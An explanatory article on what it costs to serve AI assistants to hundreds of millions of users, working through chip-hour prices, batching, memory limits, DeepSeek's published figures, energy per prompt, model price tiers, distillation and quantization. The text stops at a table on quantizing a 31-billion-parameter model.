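# The cost of running AI assistants for hundreds of millions of people, in the cloud or on their own devices

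## What is being paid for when an assistant answers?

An AI assistant is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, typed or spoken, and answers it or carries it out. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri are among the best known. For most of the 2010s, assistants were voice programs that set timers, played music and read out the weather. Many now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to write new text one small piece at a time. These newer assistants can do much more but need much more computing, which somebody has to pay for on every request, even when the user pays nothing.

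### How the older assistants answered

Developers for the older Alexa defined in advance what a person could ask for, and software tried to match each spoken request to one of those options. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), which describes the system from inside Amazon, calls each possible action an "intent" and each detail the user supplies a "slot", and compares them to a function and its parameters in programming. In one example, the developer of a horoscope skill (a skill is an add-on to Alexa, much like an app on a phone) defines a single intent, GetHoroscope, with one slot for the star sign and another for the date, and supplies a few sample phrases such as "get me my horoscope". Amazon's software turned the samples into a recognizer that would catch every listed phrase, and trained a statistical model to handle other wordings. The developer's own web service then looked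 up the horoscope and sent back text for Alexa to read aloud.

A timer needs even less: one intent, one slot for the duration, and a short piece of ordinary code to start the clock. Kumar and colleagues also kept each skill's language models small, so that Amazon could store them cheaply and load them quickly when a request came in.

*"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020), a study of security flaws in Alexa skills, describes how Alexa handles a request. The speaker streams the audio to Amazon's cloud, where servers find the right skill and intent. The skill replies in text, and the servers turn that text into speech for the speaker to play. So Amazon was paying for servers on every request long before language models arrived. The difference now is that a model computes every word of the reply, where the servers used to do a lookup. Nobody has to anticipate the question any more, but the cost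 of a reply now grows with its length, which it hardly did before.

### One request, from microphone to reply

Suppose somebody asks a smart speaker, "Will I need an umbrella in Leeds tomorrow?" According to Amazon (2026), the chip in the newest Echo Dot runs a little AI on the device to detect conversation and filter out background noise. The request then travels to a data center, where software turns the speech into text. AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, a page from Amazon's cloud division, describes how Alexa+, the rebuilt Alexa, then sends the request to whichever model or service suits it. The candidates include Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude.

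A language model works on tokens, units of text that average about four characters in English. The umbrella question is about ten tokens long. The assistant also sends the model standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and, in this case, a weather forecast from another service, so a ten-token question can easily become a thousand-token input.

Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. Training produces the model's parameters, a very long list of numbers, and inference is arithmetic on those numbers and the tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters. Yuan and Long (2026) estimate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that storing them takes roughly 400 gigabytes of memory, even with each number compressed to four bits.

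Inference has two stages, prefill and decode, which put very different demands on a chip, as Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. In prefill the model processes all the input tokens at once, which suits today's AI chips because they do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. In decode the model writes the reply one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. At every step the chip has to fetch parameters from memory again, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Yuan and Long count only about two operations for each byte fetched.

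That is why writing costs more than reading, and price lists reflect it. *Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) gives October 2026 rates for one Anthropic model and one Google model, and in both an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Some models also write out long reasoning before the reply. The user may never see these reasoning tokens, but they go through decode like any others, and providers bill them as output.

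When the reply is ready, speech software reads it aloud. Ma and Patterson note that people expect all this to take seconds at most.

The example answer used for arithmetic here has 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Five hundred tokens make roughly 350 words, which is a decent length for a written reply but takes more than two minutes to speak, so the answer about the umbrella would be much shorter.

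### Sharing the chip

A data-center chip costs its owner nearly the same per hour whether it serves one person or a hundred, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the chip produces in that hour. The main way to produce more is batching, which means serving many users' requests on the same chips at once. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters at each step regardless of how many requests it is serving, so a hundred requests processed together can share one fetch.

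Yuan and Long estimate that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, needs about 148 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units fully busy when it runs a model that uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. This reduces the arithmetic but spreads users across different parts of the model, so fewer of them share each fetch and the number needed rises to about 4,700. Yuan and Long are arguing for a rival chip aimed at small installations, which gives them a reason to make the usual chips look wasteful. The mechanism is not in much doubt, though, since Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, also identify memory as the bottleneck in decode and batching as a way to ease it.

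Batching slows each user's answer. In one of Yuan and Long's comparisons, an eight-chip machine running DeepSeek-R1 serves about sixteen users at 17 tokens per second each. With a hundred users on the same machine, the cost per token drops by more than half, but each user gets only 6 tokens per second, and the example answer takes 83 seconds instead of 29. A provider that wants quick answers has to give up some of the saving.

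The provider also has to keep its chips busy. Utilization is the share of a chip's paid-for time in which it does useful work. If a chip costs $3 an hour and can generate three million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $1 when the chip is fully busy and $3 at one-third utilization. Demand for an assistant rises and falls over the day, and the provider needs enough chips for the busiest minute, so some will be idle at four in the morning. Rijo counts this spare capacity among the things that determine the cost of a request.

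### From one answer to a yearly bill

Companies train a model once, or at intervals when they update it. Inference goes on for as long as people use it. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* draws this contrast and adds that training has historically taken most of the spending on AI computing, with the balance now shifting toward inference. A training bill stays the same when another million people sign up. The inference bill does not, and its size follows from a simple equation:

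yearly bill = users × requests per user per year × cost per request

If 500 million users each make five requests a day and each request costs a tenth of a cent, the total is 2.5 billion requests and $2.5 million a day, or about $0.9 billion a year. This usage is close to ChatGPT's in mid-2025, when it had more than 500 million weekly users and received 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to Axios figures repeated in TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. The tenth of a cent is a round number within the range of October 2026 list prices. At the rates Rijo gives, the example answer sells for 0.035 cents on Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model and 0.7 cents on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

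The equation multiplies its terms, so the total changes in proportion to each one. At one cent per request, the same 500 million people cost $9 billion a year, and at a hundredth of a cent they cost $91 million. At a tenth of a cent, five requests a day cost only $1.83 per person a year. Training can cost as much as inference at this scale. If a company spent $1 billion training the model and spread it over one year of those requests, training would add about another tenth of a cent to each answer. Doubling the number of requests would halve the training cost per answer but leave the inference cost per answer unchanged.

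The real numbers of users and devices are now well past 500 million:

- ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to OpenAI figures that DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relays from Bloomberg.
- Alexa runs on more than 600 million devices, according to AWS, and Amazon puts the customers using the new Alexa at "hundreds of millions".
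- Apple has more than 2.5 billion active devices, a figure its chief executive, John Ternus, confirmed on November 2, 2026, as AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience* (2026) reports.

These counts don't measure the same thing. Apple's is an installed base, the devices people already have, across every major product line, so someone with a phone, a watch and a laptop counts three times. The terms of the equation also change. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced only on July 31 that it had passed one billion active users. Amazon says people talk to the new Alexa two to three times more than before, so its requests per user went up at the same time as the computing behind each request. Voice is also spreading beyond the smart speaker. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarizes an interview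 in which OpenAI's Adam Fry said that 250 million people a week now use voice with ChatGPT.

### Cost, price and gross margin

Cost is what the provider spends to produce an answer, and price is what it charges, which can be much higher or lower. Rijo points out that a provider may price below cost to win customers, or above it to recover what it spent on training, and that a flat monthly fee covers light and heavy users alike. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected.

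Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $8 of computing, and there are no other direct costs, $12 is left and the gross margin is 60 percent. If the same person starts asking twice as much, the margin falls to 20 percent. Apple, which earns most of its money from devices, had a gross margin of 50.1 percent on revenue of $109.4 billion in the quarter that ended on June 27, 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple reports blockbuster third quarter results* (2026), so its direct costs were about $55 billion. Most of the direct cost of a phone comes before the sale, but an assistant that runs on servers keeps costing money afterwards, and heavier users cost more to serve.

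### Where the work runs and who pays for it

The computing can happen in the model provider's cloud, as when someone types a question into ChatGPT. It can happen on servers that the device maker runs for its customers, as Amazon does for most of Alexa's work. Or it can happen on the phone, computer or speaker itself, which engineers call on-device inference.

When an assistant runs on servers, many users share each chip and the company behind the assistant pays for it all. With on-device inference, the owner has already bought the chip and pays for the electricity, so one more request costs the company almost nothing. But a phone has only one user, so it can't batch requests from different people. Ma and Patterson add that mobile devices have tighter energy limits and run models with far fewer parameters and shorter inputs, so a phone can't simply take over what the servers do.

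To pay for the work that stays on servers, a company can charge a subscription, sell advertising next to the answers, or include the assistant in something people already pay for. Amazon includes Alexa+ in its Prime shopping program at no extra charge, according to Hively (2026) in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. Usage limits don't bring in money directly, but they reduce costs. A company can cap messages to reduce the number of requests per user, or use a cheaper model to reduce the cost per request. Google did the latter on October 9, 2026, when it restricted free Gemini accounts to its Flash-Lite model and kept the more expensive models for paying customers, according to Rijo.

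The remaining option is to include the cost in the price of the device. A stronger chip moves some of the work off the servers, and the buyer pays for it upfront. Amazon charges $99.99 for the newest Echo Dot, AI chip included, but that is a single payment, and a household that talks to the speaker often adds to the server bill for as long as it uses the device.

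## What does one answer cost to produce in the cloud?

A provider pays for chips by the hour and gets tokens out of them by the second, so the cost of a token comes from one division:

cost per token = hourly price of the chips ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilization)

Writing a token costs more than reading one, so calculating the cost of an answer takes two of these divisions, one for its input and one for its output.

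### An hour of a chip

Most of the hourly cost is the chip itself. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of owning an Nvidia A800, an older data-center chip. The purchase price, spread over three years, comes to $0.64 an hour. Electricity adds $0.08 and maintenance $0.06, for a total of just under $0.80. This excludes the rest of the server, the network and the staff. Renting comparable computing from a big cloud company cost $2.82 to $5.64 an hour.

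The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys the market for newer chips and publishes their hourly costs alongside its speed tests. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* puts one Nvidia B200 at $1.73 an hour for the largest cloud companies, $2.07 for the smaller specialist clouds and $2.60 at retail. The same answer from the same chip can therefore cost about 50% more at the retail rate than at the largest cloud companies' rate.

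### Why memory sets the pace

The other big term in the formula is tokens per second, which in decode depends mostly on memory speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates this for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At four bits each, the parameters fill 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass over all the parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

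One such pass processes the whole input, which is 8,000 tokens long in Epoch AI's example. A 1,000-token reply takes a thousand passes, and the rack spends 0.87 seconds just fetching the same numbers repeatedly.

Batching spreads that 0.87 seconds over many people, but each user also adds some reading time that can't be shared. As a model reads, it computes a set of numbers for each token and uses them again when processing later tokens. The chips store these numbers in the KV cache (for "keys and values"), and every user has a separate one. In Epoch AI's example, it takes up about 265 megabytes per user, and the rack has to read it again at every step. A full batch therefore needs 869 milliseconds to read the parameters, plus half a millisecond for each user.

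With 100 users in the batch, each user's share of the rack's time is 9.2 milliseconds. With 400 it is 2.7, and with about 870 it is 1.5. Larger batches save nothing more, because the arithmetic units are fully busy and each further user adds another 1.5 milliseconds. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $1.86 per chip-hour for a large owner of GB200s. At that rate, the hardware cost of one such reply falls from $0.00034 with 100 users to $0.00006 with 870. With longer inputs, the saving stops at a smaller batch, about 130 users for 25,000 tokens.

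Real machines do worse than this. When Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 benchmark runs, the chips reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed.

### Cheap or fast

Batching slows each answer because every user waits for the whole batch to finish a step before getting the next token. The figures below, from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, show how cost changes with speed for requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, with input and output counted together in the cost. The second column shows how long the example answer's 500 output tokens take at each speed.

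| Speed for each user | Time to write the example answer | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens/s | 17 s | 2,207 | $0.28 |
| 50 tokens/s | 10 s | 1,779 | $0.35 |
| 100 tokens/s | 5 s | 1,221 | $0.51 |
| 200 tokens/s | 2.5 s | 592 | $1.06 |

Going from the slowest speed to the fastest nearly quadruples the cost. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed people find acceptable, so a provider with ordinary chat users can use the slower, cheaper speeds near the top of the table.

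Running more requests at once eventually saves little money while still slowing each user down. Zhuang and colleagues sent 2,993 medical requests to a 32-billion-parameter model on two A800 GPUs. With eight requests running at a time, the whole set cost about $0.61 and each user got 31 tokens a second. With 64 at a time, it cost $0.19 and each user got 13 tokens a second. Doubling again to 128 saved only two more cents and cut the speed to 7. Erdil (2025) models the same trade-off in *Inference economics of language models* and includes network speed, which matters when a model is too big for one chip because the chips have to exchange results at every step.

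### Getting more tokens from the same chips

**Prompt caching.** A provider can keep the KV cache after a reply is finished and skip prefill for any repeated input the cache still holds. Much of the input is repeated, because the assistant's standing instructions are the same for everyone and each new turn of a conversation sends all the earlier turns again. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, published figures for one day of its service in early 2025, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. Of the 608 billion input tokens that day, 56.3 percent were already in the cache. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million for those and $0.55 per million for the rest. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output, which is usually the larger part of the bill.

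**Mixture of experts.** In DeepSeek's models, each layer has 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token uses eight of them. That cuts R1's arithmetic to about an eighteenth, but fewer users share each read of memory. DeepSeek therefore spread the experts over 144 chips for decode, with two or three on each, so that every chip collects the tokens that need its experts from a very large pool of users. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, attribute most of the advantage of Nvidia's newest racks, where 72 chips share one fast network, to this wide spreading.

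**Speculative decoding.** A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Each correct guess saves one full read of the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size but raises total output only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because prefill doesn't get faster. The gain depends on how good the guesses are. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that fixing one numerical bug raised the share of accepted guesses from 57 to 70 percent for DeepSeek V4, the successor to R1. Guessing also takes extra arithmetic, and Shan and colleagues found that it makes performance worse with very large batches, where the chips have no arithmetic capacity to spare.

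**Separate servers for prefill and decode.** Prefill needs fast arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, so a provider can run them on separate machines and tune each for its stage. DeepSeek does this, with 32 chips in each prefill group and 144 in each decode group. Shan and colleagues split the work this way on a GB200 rack and got up to five times the throughput of a B200 run. Some of that gain came from the rack itself and from spreading the model's experts across many chips, so the split alone accounts for less of it. A provider can instead keep both stages on the same chips and start the next batch's prefill while decode waits on memory. By Epoch AI's formulas, that cuts the time for a batch of 870 users by about 40 percent.

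These savings don't simply multiply, because speculative decoding and overlapped prefill both use the limited arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. Nvidia, which sells the chips, advertises a gain of up to 20 times from combining separate servers, wide spreading of experts, four-bit numbers and speculative decoding. The improvement of one model on one kind of chip is a better guide. According to the PyTorch engineers, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from about 2,200 tokens a second per GB300 chip in April 2026 to about 11,200 in June, with each user still getting roughly 50 tokens a second. Some of that fivefold gain came from switching on speculative decoding, and the rest from better software.

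### Pricing the example answer

DeepSeek posted its figures on March 1, 2025, as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports. They are the most complete set that any large provider has made public. The company ran its V3 and R1 models on servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. It assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, or $16 per server. On average a server read about 73,700 input tokens a second or wrote about 14,800 output tokens. For the example answer:

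- input: $16 ÷ (73,700 × 3,600) = $0.06 per million tokens, so 1,000 tokens cost $0.00006
- output: $16 ÷ (14,800 × 3,600) = $0.30 per million tokens, so 500 tokens cost $0.00015

The total is $0.00021, or about a fiftieth of a cent.

These two lines leave out utilization because the speeds are already averages over a whole day of real traffic, including quiet periods on DeepSeek's inference servers. As a check, multiplying the two rates by the day's 608 billion input and 168 billion output tokens gives about $87,100, and DeepSeek reported a daily cost of $87,072.

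If 500 million people each got five answers a day, the 912.5 billion answers a year would cost about $190 million, or 38 cents a person. The round figure of a tenth of a cent per answer, used earlier to show how the yearly bill grows, was nearly five times too high for this model.

DeepSeek's reported speeds hold up well. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, tried to reproduce them on 96 H100 chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server. At the same $16 an hour per server, the example answer costs $0.00018.

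The $2 rent is less certain, because it is an assumption and not what DeepSeek paid. The input speed also counts cached tokens, which take almost no computation. If none of the example answer's input were cached, the input would cost about $0.14 per million tokens, the answer $0.00029 and the year's total about $260 million. However, DeepSeek's typical request was much longer than the example, with an average of nearly 5,000 tokens of earlier text to refer back to for each new token, so a short exchange should cost a little less than these averages suggest. The service was also slow, at 20 to 22 tokens a second, so the example answer would take about 24 seconds to write.

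Newer hardware makes the same model much cheaper to run. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 26,156 input and 13,386 output tokens a second for each GB200 chip. At SemiAnalysis' 2026 figure of $1.86 an hour, the example answer costs $0.00004. That is a fifth of DeepSeek's figure, but the comparison overstates the new chip's advantage, because $1.86 is what a large owner pays and the $2 used for DeepSeek's figure was a rental price. At the $1.17 an hour that SemiAnalysis gives as the owner's cost of an H100, the earlier LMSYS run would cost $0.00011 per answer, and the new chips and software would have cut the cost to a little over a third.

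Providers have used much of that gain to run bigger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1. SemiAnalysis measured its cost on GB200 racks at $0.057 per million tokens, with each user getting 64 tokens a second. A request of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens therefore costs $0.0005. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, as it did in DeepSeek's figures, the example answer costs about $0.00014. Even if output accounted for the request's entire cost, the example answer would cost $0.00026.

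This is the best case. SemiAnalysis warns that when prefill and decode run on separate chips, it divides by only one group of chips, so those figures aren't directly comparable with figures for simpler set-ups. Running the same model on B200s, which come in groups of eight, cost $0.30 per million tokens at 50 tokens a second per user, or about $0.0007 for the example answer.

| Model and chips | Chip-hour | Example answer | 500 million users for a year |
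|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3/R1 on H800, DeepSeek's own service | $2.00 | $0.00021 | $190 million |
| Same model on H100, LMSYS | $2.00 | $0.00018 | $170 million |
| Same model on GB200, LMSYS | $1.86 | $0.00004 | $36 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 racks, SemiAnalysis | $1.86 | $0.00014 | $130 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200, SemiAnalysis | $1.73 | $0.0007 | $660 million |

Only the first row comes from a service with real customers. The others are benchmarks on chips that always had another request waiting, so a real provider's costs would be higher.

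### OpenAI's couple of hundred chips

OpenAI doesn't publish figures like DeepSeek's. The nearest thing is a June 2026 report in The Information by Stephanie Palazzolo. Citing one person with knowledge of the discussions, she wrote that OpenAI engineers had told colleagues about a way to more than halve the cost of inference. When they used it for people who visit ChatGPT without an account, the number of Nvidia chips needed to serve them reportedly fell at one point to "just a couple hundred".

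DeepSeek's numbers make the figure of 200 chips for ChatGPT less surprising. Two hundred H800s make 25 servers, which cost $9,600 a day at $16 an hour each. At DeepSeek's 2025 speeds, they could produce about 46 million example answers a day. If logged-out visitors sent 2 percent of the 2.5 billion prompts that ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025, that would be 50 million prompts, which a couple of hundred chips could have served with the methods of early 2025.

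Palazzolo thought these visitors probably don't use ChatGPT much, since OpenAI limits what they can do. Nobody has reported how many answers the chips produced or which model they were running, so the story doesn't give a cost per answer. OpenAI could also have been giving these visitors a smaller model. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* notes that the number of chips before the change is also unknown, and that the gains may not carry over to the full product, where people hold long conversations and use many more features. The techniques are unknown too, though Palazzolo lists caching, batching, lower precision and routing as possibilities. The report does support the conclusion that a leading company could still find a twofold saving in software in the middle of 2026.

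### How cost compares with price

DeepSeek also calculated that its day would have earned $562,027 if every token had sold at R1's list price, against a cost of $87,072. It called this a cost-profit margin (profit divided by cost) of 545 percent, which is equivalent to a gross margin of 85 percent. The company said it earned much less in practice because V3 sold for far less than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night (repeated in Mishra, 2025, *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*).

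At those list prices the example answer would have sold for about $0.0014, nearly seven times what it cost. The October 2026 prices quoted earlier were $0.00035 for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and $0.007 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The DeepSeek V4 Pro estimate of $0.00014 is well below both, but we can't work out either company's margin from it, because neither publishes the size of its models or how many tokens a chip produces with them. A larger model might cost several times as much to run.

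Even for a public model, the price can differ greatly from the calculated cost. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack can generate about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6. At $134 an hour for the rack, that is about $0.09 per million output tokens, including the cost of reading the input. Moonshot, Kimi's maker, charges $4.00, yet Epoch AI also guesses that it sells the model at close to cost. Both the guess and the speed estimate can be right only if Moonshot's servers are far slower than estimated, or if most of its cost lies outside the chips. The speed estimate looks optimistic because the benchmark runs behind it used far fewer chips than a full rack, but that is unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap.

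Kobrosly (2026), in *The Economics of AI Inference (as of Q2 2026)*, estimates that a provider's full serving cost is three to four times the bare chip cost, because of spare machines, safety filtering, memory for long conversations and service guarantees. This is an outsider's estimate on a personal blog. Multiplying DeepSeek's $0.00021 by three to four would bring the cost of the example answer to between $0.0006 and $0.0008, still under a tenth of a cent.

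### The electricity in a prompt

Google is one of the few companies to have measured the energy an assistant uses in normal service. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. This includes the energy used by every model behind the app, including those that route and rank requests, by idle machines held in reserve, and by the data centers' cooling and power losses.

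According to Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, AI chips used 58 percent of this energy, and ordinary processors and memory used 24 percent. Reserve machines and data-center overhead used the other 18 percent. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 watt-hours when they counted only busy AI chips in Google's most efficient data centers, a method closer to that of most earlier studies. Including the rest of the system more than doubles the energy, so any cost estimate that starts from a chip benchmark may be too low.

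Zhuang and colleagues assume electricity costs one yuan, or about 14 cents, per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the 0.24 watt-hours used for one answer cost $0.00003, about a sixth of the example answer's cost on DeepSeek's servers. For 500 million people asking five questions a day, the electricity would cost about $31 million a year. The earlier totals already include this cost, because the hourly price of a chip covers its power.

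Multiplying the median by the number of queries can underestimate total energy use, however, because a few very long requests can use as much energy as many short ones. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for large models on H100 chips. But they estimated that a billion queries a day would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours, an average of 0.7 watt-hours each, which is more than twice the median. If a tenth of the queries were long, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. The researchers work at Microsoft and, like Google's team, were assessing their own employer's business, but the two groups reached similar medians by different methods.

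### What the arithmetic leaves out

DeepSeek's figures are low partly because it moved spare servers to research and training when traffic fell at night. It used up to 278 servers to answer users, and 227 on average. A company with no other work for the spare servers would pay for all 278 around the clock, and its daily bill would be $106,752, 23 percent more than DeepSeek's. The difference would be larger if demand were more uneven, as it might be for an assistant that people in one country mostly use in the evening.

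Looking something up on the web can cost more than the answer itself. If the assistant reads 5,000 tokens of search results, none of which will be cached, they cost about $0.0007 at DeepSeek's uncached rate. That is more than three times the cost of the whole example answer, not counting the search engine's own costs. Reasoning tokens also add to the cost, because they count as output at $0.30 per million.

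The figures above exclude the speech software that a voice assistant needs. However, a spoken reply uses only about four tokens a second, so after the first sentence the provider can generate the rest in a large, slow batch, which is cheaper, without the user noticing.

Safety filters are usually models too, and they read the request, the reply or both. If a model as large as DeepSeek's reread all 1,500 tokens of the example answer, it would add about $0.0002 and double the cost. A small filter would add much less.

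The formula leaves out staff costs. A hypothetical team of 1,000 engineers at $500,000 each, which would not be extravagant for a product with 500 million users, would cost $500 million a year, more than two and a half times the DeepSeek computing bill. But if people asked ten times as many questions, the chip bill would grow about tenfold, while the same engineers might well be enough.

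## How much cheaper is a smaller model, and what does it lose?

With a smaller model, a chip fetches fewer parameters and does less arithmetic at each step, so it generates more tokens per hour. The big American companies keep their models' sizes secret, but they publish prices, which differ greatly between the top and bottom of each company's range.

### The price ladder in December 2026

The table uses standard list prices from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Pricing* page, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* and, for the Flash-Lite model, Google's price page for developers. The last row is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. LM Market Cap, a price-comparison site, lists what it costs to use one on somebody else's servers. The right-hand column multiplies each price by five answers a day for 500 million people.

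| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Example answer | 500 million users for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.028 | $25.6 billion |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Google Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $0.014 | $12.8 billion |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.007 | $6.4 billion |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.0053 | $4.8 billion |
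| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $0.0035 | $3.2 billion |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $0.0016 | $1.4 billion |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00035 | $320 million |
| Gemma 4 31B (open weights) | $0.12 / $0.37 | $0.0003 | $280 million |

The example answer costs 80 times as much on Astra or Fable as on Luna or Haiku, and 92 times as much as on Gemma. Prices also change. In October, a Google promotion had cut the cost of the example answer on Gemini 4 Argon to 0.7 cents. The promotion ended on November 30, and the same answer now costs 1.4 cents.

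Gemma is cheap because it has only 31 billion parameters, not because its weights are open. Kimi K2.6 also has open weights, but it has a trillion parameters, and Moonshot charges $4.00 per million output tokens for it. At that price, the 500 output tokens alone cost $0.002, more than the whole answer costs on Flash-Lite.

The gap in cost could be wider or narrower than the gap in price, depending on each company's margin on each model. A low price per token also saves less if the model splits the same text into more tokens. *Beyond Benchmarks* tested models on medical requests in Chinese, which one model split into 2.1 million tokens and most of the others into about 1.3 million.

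Long inputs shrink the price gap much further. Suppose somebody asks about a 150,000-token document that the provider has cached. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens on Fable. On Haiku, every price goes up fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count toward that limit. With the document, the example answer costs $0.058 on Fable and $0.009 on Haiku, so Fable is about six times as expensive.

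### Teaching a small model to imitate a large one

Much of the quality of today's small models comes from distillation, which means training a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described the standard method.

Both models read the same text. At each position, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 90 percent to Canberra, 8 percent to Sydney and 2 percent to Melbourne. The student would see only the word Canberra in ordinary training text, but the teacher's probabilities also show it how plausible each wrong answer is.

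With a confident teacher, that extra information sits in very small numbers, so developers flatten the probabilities first:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j

Here z is the teacher's raw score for a token and T is the temperature. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 2 the three cities get 69, 21 and 10 percent. The student's scores go through the same formula, and training then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this loss:

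loss = α × T² × KL(teacher, student) + (1 − α) × ordinary loss

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's flattened probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The ordinary loss is larger when the student gives a lower probability to the token that actually came next. The weight α sets the balance between the two. Flattening reduces the first term's effect on the parameters by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate.

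This method needs the teacher's full probabilities. In a simpler one that needs only text, the teacher answers many questions and developers train the student on the answers. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train six existing open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6 percent, the 7-billion one 55.5 percent and the 1.5-billion one 28.9 percent. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the 32-billion student saves little arithmetic, but it fits on one or two chips, while R1 needs a whole server.

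When a student model trained only on its teacher's answers makes a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, and further errors tend to follow. Newer methods therefore have the student generate the answers used in training. The teacher computes its own probabilities for every token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them, which corrects the mistakes this particular student makes. The teacher only has to process each answer, which costs less than generating one.

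Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a general version in 2023 as *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. Alibaba's Qwen team applied the idea to an 8-billion-parameter model in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). After ordinary distillation, the model scored 55.0 percent on the same AIME problems. On-policy distillation raised the score to 74.4 percent and took 1,800 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, reached 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU-hours.

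Distillation saves money when it lets a provider use a smaller model for a job that used to need a bigger one. It doesn't make a model of a given size cheaper to run.

### Storing the same model in fewer bits

Quantization keeps the number of parameters the same but stores each one less precisely. Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per parameter. Quantizing to four bits leaves only 16 possible values, so the software divides the parameters into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If a group's scale is 0.02, the parameter 0.137 is stored as the whole number 7. The chip then multiplies 7 by 0.02 to get 0.14, a rounding error of 0.003.

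The table shows the arithmetic for Gemma 4 31B on an Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from it.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters | Time to read them once | Memory left for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62 GB | 18.5 ms | 18 GB |
| 8 | 31 GB | 9.3 ms | 49 GB |
| 4 | 15.5 GB | 4.6 ms | 64.5 GB |

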